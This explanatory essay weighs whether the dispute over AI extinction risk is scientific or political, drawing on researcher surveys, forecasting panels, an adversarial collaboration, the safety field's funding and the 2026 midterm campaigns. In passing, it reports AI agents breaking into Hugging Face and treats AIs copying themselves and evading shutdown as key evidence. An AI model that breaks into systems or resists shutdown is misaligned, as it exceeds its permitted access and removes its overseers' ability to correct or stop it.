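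If this kind of refusal meant that researchers who see a risk of at least 10% were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be 34%, not 51%. For the true share to be only 10%, they would have to be more than nine times as likely to answer. The response rate was only about 10%, so the survey can't establish whether half of AI researchers hold this view or a third do, but it is good evidence that the view is common.

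Other samples are less reliable. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which seems to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Both figures can be correct, since the second also counts researchers who wanted to stop development, but they give different impressions.

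In the same sample, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The group may not be typical of the field, since 26.2% thought some AI systems could already improve themselves with little human help.

Optimism about AI varies widely between surveys. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. When the Pew Research Center asked a comparable question in 2025, the figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public. Practitioners and experts were more optimistic than the public in both surveys, so the gap is better established than either group's level of optimism.

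### Forecasters and official reviewers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, is now questioning a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people. That is a better question than one about "doom", because survivors could agree on whether the event had happened. A *Bloomberg* article, published in a Greek version by Insider.gr, calls the panel the best attempt so far to forecast AI. It says AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

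The panel's experts expect more progress than the public does, but much less than the heads of AI companies do. According to Portfolio, the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%.

The institute also misreported some of its panel's answers. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly, but it reported the answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. These can differ widely, since a panellist who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect a fifth of the others to call it rapid. Outside readers complained, and the institute corrected both its report and its post, according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. One commenter thanked both the institute and the blogger who had explained the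 error. Corrections of this kind are a good sign in a scientific dispute.

Governments have their own review, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 100 experts. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is far more worried about catastrophe than LeCun is. The February 2026 edition judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. It also reported that experts disagree about how likely such an escape is. If Bengio had wanted to use the report to campaign, he would probably have left out this disagreement. That edition appeared five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its judgement of existing systems needs to be reassessed.

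### Eight weeks in search of a decisive question

If the dispute is scientific, people on both sides should be able to name evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. It published the outcome in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and a peer-reviewed version followed as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

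The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all specialists, and staff at the foundation Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. For eight weeks, both groups read background material and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

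Their main task was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by about 2030, would change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
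|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small shift was only partly due to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The institute gives an example of a fairly good crux. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% names an event she thinks has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. The two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 1%, as Bayes' rule requires. By the institute's measure, learning the answer to such a question is between 5% and 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

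One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. It notes that people this far apart were unlikely to find a single question that would bring them together, because if they had known of one, they would already have disagreed less.

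Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the gap wasn't due to ignorance of the other side's case. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

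When the institute asked about the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. That question also covered disasters that would halve the population or leave people very unhappy. The longer period and the wider range of disasters may each explain some of the agreement.

The participants also started from different reference classes. The sceptics thought of how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The Hugging Face incident was this kind of demonstration, although the agents did not copy themselves or resist being switched off. Asking the same 22 people for their estimates again would be worthwhile.

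By the signs in the previous section, these participants were having an honest dispute over facts, since they shared tests and gave critics real answers. However, a highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which fits this description less well. The institute thinks participants mainly trusted that peers who changed their minds would have noticed something new, which is sensible. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group can keep the same view for a long time, like the townspeople who all agreed about their water on the basis of two clues.

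The study was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed. It shows that a carefully organised argument can fail to bring such people's views together, but not that argument is useless among AI researchers in general.

### How AI safety became a field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community behind many of these estimates in a 2024 article, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that effective altruists, students of existential risk and longtermists (who give great weight to people in the far future) have merged into one community. Its members sustain it through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, technical research and prize competitions, and they take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and colleagues want outsiders to understand how the community combines moral convictions with factual claims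 before those outsiders accept the claims.

If they are right, an official who consults a forecaster, a company's safety researcher and a think tank may hear the same opinion from all three. The adversarial collaboration shows how close the links are. Open Philanthropy funded it, and Open Philanthropy's staff helped find the concerned participants. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

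Defenders of the field reply that every new science needs somebody to build it. In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation chose whom to fund and train to create the field its officer Warren Weaver named "molecular biology", and nobody now doubts the structure of DNA because of that. Defenders also point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio spent their careers on neural networks, not in effective altruism, and began to warn of extinction only around 2023. AI Impacts found its survey respondents through lists of publications rather than forums.

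This is a good reply to the claim that only members of the community are worried. It is weaker against the concern that opinions aren't independent, because researchers outside the community may have picked up their 10% figure from people inside it. Biologists also had experiments that could embarrass their funders. Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, looks for the source of the warnings in the technology industry's ideologies. But faith in progress is also one of those ideologies, so the same approach would discredit the optimists.

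### Letters, resignations and calls to slow down

There is a movement to slow AI down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Volunteers with the group PauseAI protest outside companies' offices. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

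The following month, researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed. Part of their evidence is a survey in which a minority of respondents, 38%, gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A mild form of this consensus may exist, since 72% of respondents in the later AI Impacts survey wanted more safety research. But wanting more research does not imply support for a treaty to stop the technology.

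In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within the next decade. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term.

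The date then changed as the number spread. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, but the summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", although the article itself gives it correctly. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made the same mistake while attacking the number, and gave the deadline as 2030. Activists had done something similar with the twelve years of climate policy, but in this case a critic also got the date wrong.

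On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to slow down and let independent evaluators in. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this wasn't enough, because the companies could stop without waiting for one another. Irving puts the chance of extinction at about one half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that largely agrees with Coxon, included him in a series of interviews with company staff. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews show what some insiders think but not how common those views are.

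Not all of this activity is campaigning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, examines what might happen if AI systems took over AI research. Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz are among its co-authors. Because some of them work for rival companies with different commercial interests, the paper is better evidence of a shared scientific question than a letter from like-minded people would be.

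The White House has mostly taken the other side. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would suit it. Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* reports that the administration has pressed companies to stay ahead of China. But on 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court. The administration has therefore accepted that there is something to control but still opposes binding rules.

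### The elections of November 2026

Both sides also tried to choose the lawmakers who will write any binding rules. The following table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Well-known backers | Marc Andreessen | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
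| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Alex Bores, author of New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Bores lost his primary in June. Both networks claimed success in November, but neither count measures what voters think of AI. Leading the Future won 85% of its races partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its affiliates did worse when they took risks. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that one affiliate and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, but Democrats were winning in many unlikely places that night for other reasons.

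The donors on both sides are largely from the technology industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, and that he and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns. In September he backed out of a further $25 million donation to the network, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) notes that the campaign for tougher rules also has a transparency problem.

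Voters did turn against AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds thought it would do society more harm than good. Exit polls also found that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, although earlier polls had placed AI well down the list of voters' concerns. Much of the anger was about data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how opposition to them shaped important races, and HR NEWS links that opposition more to electricity bills than to abstract fears. Someone who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill may not be worried about extinction. The elections therefore show a strong movement against the AI industry, but only part of that movement is about preventing catastrophe.

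### Who profits from which belief?

AI companies warn that the products they sell might cause a catastrophe. Critics suspect that these warnings are advertising, because they make the products seem powerful. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that the warnings were "a marketing stunt" and added that executives soften their language in public. His resignation makes him more credible on this point, since a former employee has less reason to promote the company.

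Anthropic reportedly also planned to warn investors of catastrophic or existential risks before selling shares to the public. This is weak evidence either way, because lawyers list even remote dangers in share-offering documents to protect the company from lawsuits. Stricter regulation might also help Anthropic by burdening smaller competitors, as Sacks suspected. But a company can be right about a danger and still profit from the rule that reduces it, as DuPont did when it sold substitutes for CFCs.

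Sceptics have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that regulation might slow. LeCun left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to language models, so he has a commercial reason to think they will disappoint. Hanania's post about which experts to trust carries an advertisement for Mechanize, the company run by the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, and he receives credit for job applicants who use his links. None of this shows that LeCun or Hanania is wrong, but a reader who discounts Hubinger's estimate because Anthropic pays him should discount their views too. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

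Forecasting bodies are not neutral either. Open Philanthropy, which supports much of the work on AI risk, funded the adversarial collaboration. If the foundation wanted the study to increase alarm, that did not happen. The concerned group ended less worried than it began, and the sceptics barely changed their views.

The evidence on how people who change sides are treated is mixed. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Hubinger, by contrast, published his estimate while working at Anthropic. The founders of Mechanize moved in the opposite direction, from Epoch AI, a research group with funding from Open Philanthropy, to a company for automating work.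 This angered many people in AI safety, but safety researchers still answer their arguments in detail.

### Do people's policies predict their facts?

In a political movement one would expect people who fear AI to want it slowed and people who don't to want it left alone. AI researchers fit this pattern poorly. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Yet 51% saw a risk of at least 10%. Even if everybody who preferred a slower pace belonged to that 51%, the remaining 17 points, a third of the group, did not prefer one. (This assumes that the people who answered the two questions were similar.)

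Some of those respondents may think that a slowdown would hand the lead to less careful developers, or that AI will cure enough diseases to justify the danger. Whatever their reasons, they treat the size of the risk and the right policy as separate questions. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did too, judging the risk to be low but still unacceptable. One argued that a 1% chance that most of humanity would die called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

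The pattern is stronger among politicians. Democrats campaigned against AI companies, while the industry's largest donors gave mainly to Republicans. As with climate in the early 1980s, people may soon be able to guess someone's opinion of AI risk from their opinion of regulation in general. That hasn't fully happened. Public First and Leading the Future both supported Republicans as well as Democrats, and Bannon signed the same statement as Bengio.

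### Present harms, loss of control and extinction

Nobody seriously disputes that AI already does some harm. People use it for fraud and fake pornography, and it has helped hackers. They disagree about how much harm it does. Although 83% of researchers are concerned about false information, that doesn't settle the question, because misinformation researchers disagree with one another. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that such fears were overblown, because people already had more false stories than they wanted and producing more would change little. Researchers can measure how much difference the additional stories make.

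Views on policy enter this dispute mostly through an argument about attention. Shendruk objects that talk of extinction distracts people from what is really going on, and many campaigners against present harms agree. This is also a factual claim, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments didn't cover politicians and funders, who might still be distracted because they have limited time and money.

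The claim about loss of control best fits McMullin's definition of a scientific controversy. Substantial groups of experts see merit on both sides, and new evidence arrives every few months and has some effect on people's views. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration wanted to know whether AI systems would learn to evade shutdown, so they had a shared test three years before the Hugging Face incident. Chan and colleagues come from rival companies and universities. Sacks's charge against Anthropic is political, because it concerns the company's motives for giving warnings and has no bearing on whether its models would obey an order to stop. The claim that researchers already agree on the danger is also political when campaigners use it to suggest that only the treaty remains to be discussed.

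The dispute over extinction is also live, since competent people disagree about it, but it works much less like a scientific one. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates differ by a factor of about ten thousand, and no result due in the next few years is likely to reconcile them. People's beliefs depend heavily on which comparison they start from and whom they trust. The audience at the Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book arrived with a median estimate ten times that of AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Some of that difference comes from wording, since the Harvard question asked about "unimpeded" development, but much of it probably reflects who chose to attend.

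There is so little evidence to correct estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI that policy preferences can easily influence them. A campaigner for a ban can raise an estimate from 10% to 50%, or an investor can lower one from 1% to 0.01%, without contradicting any observation. This is a reason to give little weight to anyone's exact figure, including the reassuring ones. The danger could still be real, and a reader who ignores every such figure has to assess the evidence on whether people can control AI.
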